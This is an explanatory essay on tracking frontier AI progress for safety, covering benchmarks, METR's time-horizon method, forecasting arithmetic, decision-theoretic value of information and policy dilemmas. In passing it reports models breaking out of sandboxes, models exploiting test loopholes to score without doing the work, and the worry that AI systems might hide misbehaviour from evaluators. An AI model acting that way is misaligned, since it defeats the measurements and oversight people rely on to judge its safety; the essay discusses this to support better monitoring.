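# Why tracking progress toward advanced AI matters for safety

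## What does it mean to track AI progress?

Tracking AI progress means repeatedly observing AI systems, using the same or nearly the same methods each time, to learn how capable they are and how fast they are changing. AI companies, government institutes and nonprofit research groups do this. They focus mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not they have been released. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing prose, fixing computer code, answering questions about chemistry and operating a computer on someone's behalf.

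### Building a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function built from layers of simple connected units. Its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections, called weights. An algorithm finds the weights during training, so nobody sets them by hand. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this process.

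The developer first gathers and cleans an enormous amount of data, much of it from the internet. The next step is pretraining, in which a language model receives a stretch of text and predicts what follows. The algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's weights to shrink the error slightly. (The average error is called log-perplexity, and some people use it as a measure of progress.) After billions or trillions of examples, and weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the developer has a base model. It has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming, but it only continues text, so it is not yet much use as an assistant.

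In post-training, developers may train a pretrained model further on chosen examples of the work they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, and training adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The score can reflect human preferences or, for mathematics and code, an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Developers have also trained "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. According to Bengio and colleagues, earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when in use. Measuring only the size of pretraining runs therefore underestimates progress.

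All of this uses compute, the field's term for computing resources, which are the chips and the software and infrastructure that keep them running. "Compute" can also mean the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model.

### Benchmarks, and one pair of figures

Testers usually measure what AI models can do with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which they score and compare different models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best known. It has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, contributed by nearly 1,000 experts, and each has a short answer that a computer can mark. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in hummingbirds supports. The organisers tried every candidate question on the leading models of the day and rejected those that the models could answer.

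The best score on the full set in that paper, from early 2025, was 8%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) announced a model that scored 74.2% with tools, meaning it could use outside software while it worked.

The two figures are not quite comparable. The models in the original paper had no tools, and their scores were low partly because the organisers had removed questions that models of the time could answer. But intermediate results show the same trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gave the leading score in April 2026 as 44.7%, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more* reported 53% for a newer model tested by the firm Artificial Analysis. Phan and colleagues wrote in advance that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable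 answers, but would not by itself suggest an ability to do research autonomously.

### Five things to track

"AI progress" can refer to any of five kinds of thing that people track, and benchmark scores belong to only one of them. Two people can argue about it for a long time before noticing that they mean different kinds.

The inputs to making AI are compute, money and researchers. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. How a company divides its inputs can be as informative as the total. Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that Anthropic gave about 6% of its AI research computing power to safety work in one sample week of July 2026.

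Capabilities are what the finished systems can do. To test one capability, Anthropic collected 1,829 software vulnerabilities that other people had already found and published, and checked how many its models could find again. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

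The third thing to track is how fast capabilities change. Measuring this requires a yardstick that covers several years of models, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI computes by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. It also mentions a second yardstick, on which progress sped up that year by 40%, compared with 90% on the index. Both show an acceleration but, as is fairly typical, they differ on its size.

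The fourth thing to track is AI's share in its own development. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" here means work at AL4 on Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, Mint explains, a person gives a broad instruction and keeps watch while the AI does most of the job. Mint also reports that Anthropic found no work at AL5 and derived the figures from its own internal records. The index is a prototype and describes one company.

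The last thing to track is AI's effects in the world. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the first weeks of a programme called Project Glasswing, an earlier Mythos model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, so many that the bottleneck in defence moved from finding flaws to patching them. Rediscovering old bugs on a test shows a model's capability, but a backlog of unpatched flaws in live software is an effect, which also depends on who has the model and what they do with it.

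These five can diverge. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, on tasks from its own staff's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six met the standard the organisation sets for employees.

### Measurement, indicator, forecast, threshold

METR, a nonprofit based in Berkeley, paid programmers to complete software tasks and timed them, then gave the same tasks to AI models. Lee reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks that take a human programmer about 12 hours. This estimate is a measurement of one model at one time, and it has a wide margin of error.

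An indicator is a quantity that people observe repeatedly because it bears on where AI is heading. METR's time horizon, the length of tasks a model can complete, became an indicator as results accumulated. Anthropic lists a time horizon of about four minutes for its best model in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. From the wider record, the company concludes that the time horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend.

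A forecast is a dated statement about the future, preferably with a probability attached. The simplest way to make one is to extend the trend. If models can now manage tasks of length h, and that length doubles every d months, they will manage tasks of length H in d × log₂(H/h) months. Going from 12 hours to a 40-hour working week takes about 1.7 doublings, and going to a 160-hour working month takes about 3.7. Counting from February 2026, a doubling time of four months gives dates around September 2026 and May 2027, while seven months gives February 2027 and April 2028. Two published forecasts differ by roughly this much. Anthropic, using the faster trend, wrote that tasks of several days could come into range in 2026 and tasks of several weeks in 2027. Lee, assuming a doubling every six or seven months, expected week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028. Both started from 12 hours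 but assumed different rates, so the gap between their forecasts grows the further ahead they are extended.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, that calls for stronger safeguards or a decision. For example, a company might promise not to run a model that can complete month-long tasks until it has protected the model's weights against theft by a foreign state. This promise doesn't predict when models will reach that level, and it would apply whether they did so in 2027 or 2040. But having the protection ready in time does require a forecast.

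Real thresholds are often less precise than this invented one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second threshold for biological risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company could see what higher number would have changed it.

### Recursive self-improvement

The fourth thing to track is how much AI contributes to its own development. It has become prominent because of an idea that *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can. Those machines would design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

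Recursive self-improvement is the current name for the process in which AI systems develop more capable successors, which do the same in turn. It is "full" when no human is needed. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, found that some companies apply the term to any use of AI to help improve models, while others reserve it for the fully autonomous case. Whether the process has begun depends on the definition. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next, which fits the broad definition. Anthropic says that self-improvement in the strict sense has not happened and is not inevitable.

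The speed of AI progress matters for safety, as well as the level AI has reached. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build. If the relevant capability doubles every year, systems will be twice as capable when the safeguard is ready as when work on it began. If it doubles every four months, they will be eight times as capable. In ordinary engineering, progress is limited by how fast people can work. Recursive self-improvement would loosen that limit, because each gain in capability would also increase the capacity to produce further gains, and last year's measured rate of progress could be badly out of date. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", where alignment means getting models to act in line with human intentions.

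It is unsettled whether AI self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion. Salvaggio considers both speculative. Anthropic thinks continued acceleration is more likely, but says several things could stop it: scaling up training may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and chips or electricity may run short before ideas do.

### From surveys to embedded evaluators

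Programmers have long tested AI against people at chess and other games, but systematic attempts to track the whole field are only about a decade old. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers on when AI would manage each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry. In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, began collecting benchmark results from the research literature in one public document. The same year, a group based at Stanford published the first AI Index, a yearly compendium of figures on research, investment and technical performance. In 2018 OpenAI analyzed the inputs to AI development and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2012.

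Language models then began to get too good for their tests. Lee tracks scores on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. The best model scored 43.9% when the benchmark appeared in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and by 2025 the leading scores had clustered around 90%, which is known as saturation. Humanity's Last Exam was one response. Another was METR's timed tasks, which use hours of human work as a common scale for weak and strong models.

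Governments became involved in tracking AI progress at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, which led to the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute the same year. By November 2026, outside testing before release had become routine for at least some models. Help Net Security reports that the British institute, METR and a third organisation, Frontier Design, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2.

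The newest source of figures is the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, set out three things the company would report: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents' actions, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic also said it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would monitor such figures themselves, with access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams.

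## Why would knowing the pace of progress make AI safer?

The case for tracking AI progress is mostly an argument about timing. People who build or govern AI have to decide when to prepare for dangerous abilities, and they can decide better if they have some idea when those abilities will arrive. Written out in full, the argument needs six premises:

1. AI systems will acquire some dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and nobody knows exactly when.
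2. The safeguards, laws and institutions that can deal with it take time to build.
3. Acting too late is costly.
4. Acting too early is costly too.
5. Tracking gives people a better estimate of the arrival date than they would otherwise have.
6. Those people are able and willing to act on the estimate.

If all six premises hold, tracking improves the choice of when to act. Without premises 2, 3 and 4, the date would hardly matter. If engineers could build a safeguard overnight, they could wait until the ability appeared and build it then. They could also wait if being late did no harm. And if acting early had no downside, they should act today and would not need measurements.

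Later sections discuss the main objections. Misleading measurements and a poor forecasting record both count against premise 5, that tracking gives a better estimate. Some people think the sensible preparations are worth making now whatever the forecast, which implies that premise 4 matters little. Others object to premise 6 because they expect companies and governments to ignore good information or lack the power to use it. Another objection, that published figures speed up a race between developers, is compatible with all six premises. If it is right, tracking brings forward the date it was meant to estimate, and this harm must be weighed against the benefit of better timing.

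### The costs of being late and early

Company statements from 2025 show what the approach of a dangerous ability can look like. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, collected several of them. In late February, Anthropic wrote that its next model might well need "ASL-3" safeguards. Its policy at the time required these for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic reported that it had added the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

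Anthropic's public warning gave a lead time of about three months before the safeguard had to work. Three months may be enough for a company to finish protections it is already working on, but it is far too short for a legislature. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

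Acting late is worst when the result cannot be undone. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, should they ever want to. It rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse, including the training of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, and most such chips sit in relatively few large data centres, which inspectors could find, but running the finished model takes only a few chips. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and a government that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove this to its rivals.

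More efficient training methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability. Estimates of the reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold per year. At the low end, the requirement falls to a tenth in about two years, and at the high end, in under seven months. A limit on large training runs would therefore become less effective over time, but nobody currently knows how quickly to within a factor of three or four.

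Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has in mind an international regime that could halt frontier training. Someone who would never want such a regime loses little when the option disappears. But late corrections have been difficult in other cases too. Bommasani and colleagues discuss the internet, whose designers wrote its early protocols for a small community that trusted each other. By 1976, a computing journal was reporting 339 computer-related crimes from a single year, with an average loss of $544,000. The first computer worm followed in 1988, and the old conventions still limit efforts to improve security.

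Early choices tend to persist, which is also a reason not to act too soon. Bengio and colleagues warn that early action can entrench ineffective interventions. For example, some current rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, a threshold that doesn't account for the gains from letting models compute for longer when they are used. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, worry that rapid progress could also rush decision-makers into restrictions that are too broad or that nobody can enforce.

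### A lead-time example

Suppose a dangerous ability is three doublings away on an indicator that has been doubling every four months. At that pace, the ability would arrive in 12 months. If a safeguard against it takes nine months to build, a team that starts today would finish with three months to spare.

Now suppose each doubling takes only two months. The ability arrives in six months, and the same team, starting on the same day, finishes three months late.

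More generally, if an ability is *n* doublings away, each doubling takes *d* months and the safeguard takes *B* months to build, then the team's margin is *n* × *d* − *B* months. With three doublings and nine months of work, the margin is three months if each doubling takes four months, and zero if each takes three. That difference in doubling time could easily be within the error of a measured trend.

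Tracking helps by revealing the change before the ability arrives. In the fast case, a team that watches the indicator sees the first doubling after two months instead of four. If the pace holds, it has seven months of work left and four months to do it in. It can add people, settle for a cruder safeguard, or delay the model that is expected to have the ability. One fast doubling might be a fluke, so the team has to judge how much to stake on it. But a team that isn't watching finds out in month six, when the ability is already there. (A developer can also increase the margin by slowing down the arrival of the ability, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for.)

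Real estimates of the pace are uncertain enough for this to matter. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations General Assembly established in 2025, puts the doubling time for software task length at four to seven months. Three doublings would take between 12 and 21 months, and the nine-month difference is as long as the imaginary team needs to build its safeguard.

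By the same arithmetic, legislatures would have to act even earlier. Suppose that a law takes three years to pass and bring into force, and that legislators want it to apply by the time models can complete month-long tasks, or 160 hours of human work. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it will double nine times in three years, so legislators would have to start when models could complete tasks that take people about 19 minutes. If it doubles every seven months, they could wait until models managed tasks of about four and a half hours. Few legislatures seem likely to act because a model can do 19 minutes of programming, so to be on time they would have to act on the trend, well before the current level of ability looked alarming.

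### How much is a forecast worth?

In decision theory, the "value of information" is how much better someone can expect to do by learning something before choosing. Estimating it can show which indicators of AI progress are worth having and which are not.

In another invented example, a dangerous ability has a 0.3 probability of arriving this year. If it arrives and nobody has prepared, it does 100 units of harm. Preparing takes resources worth 10 units and, to keep things simple, prevents all of the harm.

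Never preparing gives an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30. Always preparing gives a loss of 10, so without further information, preparing is the better choice. Someone with perfect foresight would prepare only in the 30% of cases where the ability was coming, for an average loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3. Perfect foresight therefore reduces the expected loss by 10 − 3 = 7.

Unlike perfect foresight, an indicator might miss a third of the true cases, even if it never gives a false alarm. It would then give a warning with probability 0.2 and stay silent with probability 0.8. The probability that the ability arrives without a warning is 0.1, so the probability of arrival given silence is 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5%. The expected harm from doing nothing after silence is therefore 12.5, which is still more than the cost of preparing, 10. Preparing is the better choice whether or not the indicator gives a warning,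 so the indicator is worth nothing.

This may seem odd, since the indicator is informative. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and silence here cuts the probability of arrival by more than half. But information only has value, in this sense, if some possible result would change what people do. The same indicator becomes useful if preparing costs 20 instead of 10:

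| Policy | Expected cost if preparing costs 10 | Expected cost if preparing costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Never prepare | 30 | 30 |
| Always prepare | 10 | 20 |
| Prepare only after a warning from the indicator | 12 | 14 |
| Prepare only when the ability is coming (perfect foresight) | 3 | 6 |

When preparing costs 20, relying on the indicator saves 6 compared with always preparing, so premise 4, that acting early is costly, has a large effect on the result. A better indicator would also help. At the original preparation cost of 10, an indicator has value only if it misses fewer than about 26% of true cases, and one that misses 10% is worth 4.3.

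The worse the possible disaster, the harder it is for an imperfect indicator to justify waiting. If harm without preparation means a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the absence of a warning justifies doing nothing only if the indicator misses fewer than about 2.4% of true cases. Perfect foresight is still worth 7, because the most it can do is prevent unnecessary preparation. Barnett similarly recommends that governments soon take relatively cheap steps to keep their options open, since nobody may be able to tell when a point of no return is near.

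Foresight also does not help people who cannot act on it. An official with no budget and no legal powers faces an expected loss of 30 whether or not they know exactly when the ability will arrive.

Forecasts are probably more useful than the example suggests, because preparing involves many separate measures, some much more expensive than others, rather than a single yes-or-no choice. Nobody needs a forecast to justify writing an emergency plan. But halting a valuable training run or inspecting every large data centre is expensive enough that people would want good evidence first about when advanced AI will arrive. Money and staff are also limited, so even people who are sure they should prepare need to know what to prepare for first.

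### Getting the defences first

When some emerging technologies protect against others, the order in which they arrive can matter as much as the dates. This is the idea behind differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) named in *Existential Risks*. Bostrom argued that people probably cannot stop the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that they have more influence over how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps over their order. He therefore recommended trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biotechnology, for example, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying the development and spread of biological weapons.

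Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into a more general tool for research funders, regulators and companies. They modelled it on climate policy, which governments have used to advance low-emission technologies sooner than they would otherwise have arrived. They distinguish between safety technologies, defensive technologies and substitutes. In a separate work also titled *Differential Technology Development*, their co-author Sandberg gives carbon capture as an example of a safety technology because it makes an existing power plant less harmful.

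Sandberg also notes that there was no strong reason for vaccines to come after long-range sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the massive pandemics that followed European contact with the Americas. The same chapter reviews attempts to ban technologies, from margarine to blinding lasers, and finds that none were completely effective. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when a single authority decides. Frontier AI does need such infrastructure for now, at least during training. But many people clearly want it, and no single authority decides because several companies and countries are competing. That makes changing the order in which technologies arrive more attractive than a ban.

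People who accept the principle can still disagree about which technologies to hurry. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to come early because he thought it would help people deal with nanotechnology and other dangers. Someone who thinks superintelligence is the greatest danger could want it to come later.

Sandbrink and colleagues say that the approach requires people to be able to anticipate or identify a technology's impacts and to change its timing relative to other technologies. They find that both are sometimes possible. Tracking can help people anticipate or identify impacts if someone measures progress in both offence and defence, since a single overall score for AI progress is little help in judging whether defence is ahead. Whittlestone and Clark give the example of a government that finds offensive security applications of AI developing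 much faster than defensive ones, and acts to improve the balance.

Chan and colleagues apply this to AI research itself. They recommend that companies compare how far AI has automated safety research with how far it has automated capabilities research, for instance by testing models on both kinds of work and surveying the staff who do them. If safety research were falling behind, a company could give it more computing power or hold back the capabilities that depended on it. Tracking can guide development along safer paths by showing people when a protective technology is behind, so that they can speed it up or slow down the technology it is meant to protect against.

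The overall pace matters even if the order of invention stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 24 months attackers will have an AI tool that finds and exploits serious software flaws. Defenders need 12 months to develop a tool that repairs the same flaws, and organisations then need six months to install the repairs, so the defence is in place six months before the attackers have their tool. Now suppose that AI research automation doubles the speed of both development efforts but doesn't speed up installation. The attackers have their tool after 12 months, and the repairs also take 12 months, six for development and six for installation, so the defenders have no lead. If development is three times as fast, the attackers have their tool after eight months, two months before the repairs are in place.

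In each case the defenders finish their tool in half the time the attackers need, but in the last one they still lose. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that human and institutional responses may not speed up along with AI. The backlog of unpatched flaws that Anthropic reported from Project Glasswing suggests that installation can be the slow step.

Using measurements in this way has two difficulties. The first is that many abilities are useful to both attackers and defenders. A model that finds software flaws can help whoever runs it, so there may be no separate offensive and defensive scores to compare, and the outcome depends on whether defenders get to use it widely before attackers do. The second is that safety is probably harder to measure than capability. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems might hide misbehaviour, which would make it hard to know whether safety was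 improving. Comparing safety with capability could then wrongly suggest that safety was keeping pace.

### The evidence dilemma

Even with good tracking, policymakers often have to weigh AI's benefits and risks without much scientific evidence, because AI sometimes advances quickly and unexpectedly. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to harm.

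In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to developers knowing things about their systems that outsiders don't. Researchers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and companies keep much of what they learn from their own tests private. Tracking, especially by outsiders with good access, could ease both problems. But Bengio and colleagues also describe competitive pressure and poor coordination, which persist even when the evidence is available. Even with good measurements, a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Premise 6, that people are able and willing to act, must therefore be separate from premise 5.

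The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described the same dilemma between acting now and waiting in July 2026, and called it "serious but not insurmountable". One way to reduce it is to set thresholds in advance, so that new evidence of a risk triggers a response already agreed. The 2025 report describes early warning systems of this kind, and frameworks that require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. With thresholds in place, policymakers can prepare a response now and put off the expensive part until a measurement crosses one.

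Another way is to accept more kinds of evidence. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy can draw on predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as well as on harms that have already happened. They write that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. The biological warnings of 2025 were this kind of evidence, since they came from tests of what models could do. Much of the appeal of capability measurements is that they can be made before there is evidence of harm.

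A test may show that a model can answer hard questions about viruses, but whether anyone will use it to cause an outbreak depends on laboratory skills, materials, motives and other safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues found that, given the same partial evidence about large-scale risks, some experts thought such harms were decades away while others thought they could arise within the next few months. Better tracking should narrow disagreements about what AI can do more than disagreements about what will happen next.

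### The Collingridge dilemma

In the 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem similar to the evidence dilemma. He observed that people can change a technology's course fairly easily while it is new, but they cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Sandberg applies this to attempts to stop a technology, arguing that the people with a stake in it are rarely aware of it when they could have the most influence.

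Collingridge adds that people lose some control over a technology while they wait to learn more about it, even if no disaster happens in the meantime. Barnett's list has several examples from AI. A handful of factories make almost all advanced AI chips today, so governments could monitor the supply, but this would become much harder if production spread. The list also includes society's growing dependence on AI as a development that would be difficult to reverse.

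Tracking AI progress is an attempt to learn about the technology's effects earlier, while it is still easy to control. Collingridge was sceptical of relying on prediction and preferred technologies and decisions that people could correct later, when they knew more. The two approaches are compatible, and a government unsure of its forecasts has good reason to use both.

Whittlestone and Clark are more optimistic about foresight. They point out that the AI technologies troubling governments in 2021, such as facial recognition and faked video, had been in research and development for well over a decade. Governments could have seen them coming, and Whittlestone and Clark's proposal for systematic government monitoring is based partly on this. The warning signs for today's systems are at least as public, but governments have less time to act on them. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model could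 manage tasks of about four minutes. A government that began a two-year study then would have finished with a description of much weaker systems than the ones it had to govern.

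## How is AI progress measured?

The four-minute figure for Anthropic's best model of March 2024 is a point on a fitted curve. To calculate it, researchers at METR had to choose a set of tasks, find out how long people take to do them, and decide what success rate counts as being able to do a task. Different choices would have given a different number. The same is true of two other measures often cited in debates about the pace of AI: the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting text. All three apply to finished models. People also measure what goes into making a model, mainly computing power and how efficiently developers use it.

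### METR's time horizon

It is hard to know what a rise from 40% to 60% on a coding test means for actual work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed tracking progress in hours of human work, which are easier to interpret.

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each eight hours long. The other 66 tasks, called SWAA, are single steps that take a programmer between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote them so that it could also measure the weak models from before 2023. One very short task is to pick out the shell script from a list of four files. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person about nine minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies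 by a factor of 30 takes about eight hours.

METR timed professionals in software, machine learning and security. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. For 21 tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on researchers' estimates. The professionals lacked the background knowledge of someone who works on the project every day, so in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current results, METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire could do in two hours.

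An AI model then attempts each task several times, and a scoring program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to them:

p = σ(β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task, and *t* is how long the task takes a person. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A fitting program finds the values of *h* and β that best match the results. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how sharply success drops each time the task length doubles.

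Suppose a model succeeds in 77% of its attempts at half-hour tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 23% at eight-hour tasks. A curve with *h* = 120 minutes and β = 0.6 passes through all three points. For example, half an hour is two doublings below two hours, and σ(0.6 × 2) is 0.77. The 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, because σ(x) reaches 0.8 when x is about 1.39, and 1.39 / 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings below two hours. That is a fifth of the 50% horizon, similar to the real data of Kwa and colleagues, in which 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

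On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. In METR's tests, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

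### Doubling times and version 1.1

To find a trend, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. The 2025 paper covered models from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3, with 110 minutes. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon was much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

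METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measurement in January. The update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, scoring errors and loopholes that let a model score without doing the work. The suite grew to 228 tasks, and the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had human timings for only five of those and estimated the rest. METR also switched from its own testing software to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The switch accounted for a relatively small part of the changes in the results.

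| Models included | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year at the version 1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (with version 1.0 figures for models before 2023) | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR's data are consistent with both of the doubling times that people often quote as rival estimates. The doubling time is roughly seven months for the trend since 2019 and roughly four months for the trend since 2023.

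The trend since 2023 became steeper in version 1.1, even though the models had not changed, because the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The choice of tasks can matter even more. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on their own tasks.

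### How precise is a time horizon?

METR calculates its margins of error by bootstrapping. A program draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from the real data, with repeats allowed, and fits the curve again. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the estimates form the confidence interval.

The errors for different models tend to go in the same direction. If a suite contains tasks that are unusually hard for their length, every model's horizon comes out too low, but the rate of growth barely changes. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon.

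A reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports the same conclusion. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may come from a few attempts or a guess. Allowing for errors in these times widened the confidence intervals for individual horizons by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

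METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length except between two and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A model therefore has to improve much less to extend its time horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their version better predicted results they had left out when fitting it.

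This may help explain why the horizon of Anthropic's best model rose so fast, from about four minutes in March 2024 to about an hour in March 2025, since much of that rise was across the flat stretch. (The one-hour figure for the later model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is from METR's version 1.1. Anthropic lists an hour and a half.) Nguyen and Fithian show that equal steps on METR's chart are not always equal gains in ability, though they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

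A bigger problem in 2026 was that models began to outgrow the suite. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the point where its curve crosses 50% lies near or beyond the end of the data, and small changes can shift the estimate a long way. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or over a year of progress at one doubling every four months. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

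*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement. For instance, when METR asked them to design new evaluations, they produced none that its staff considered useful.

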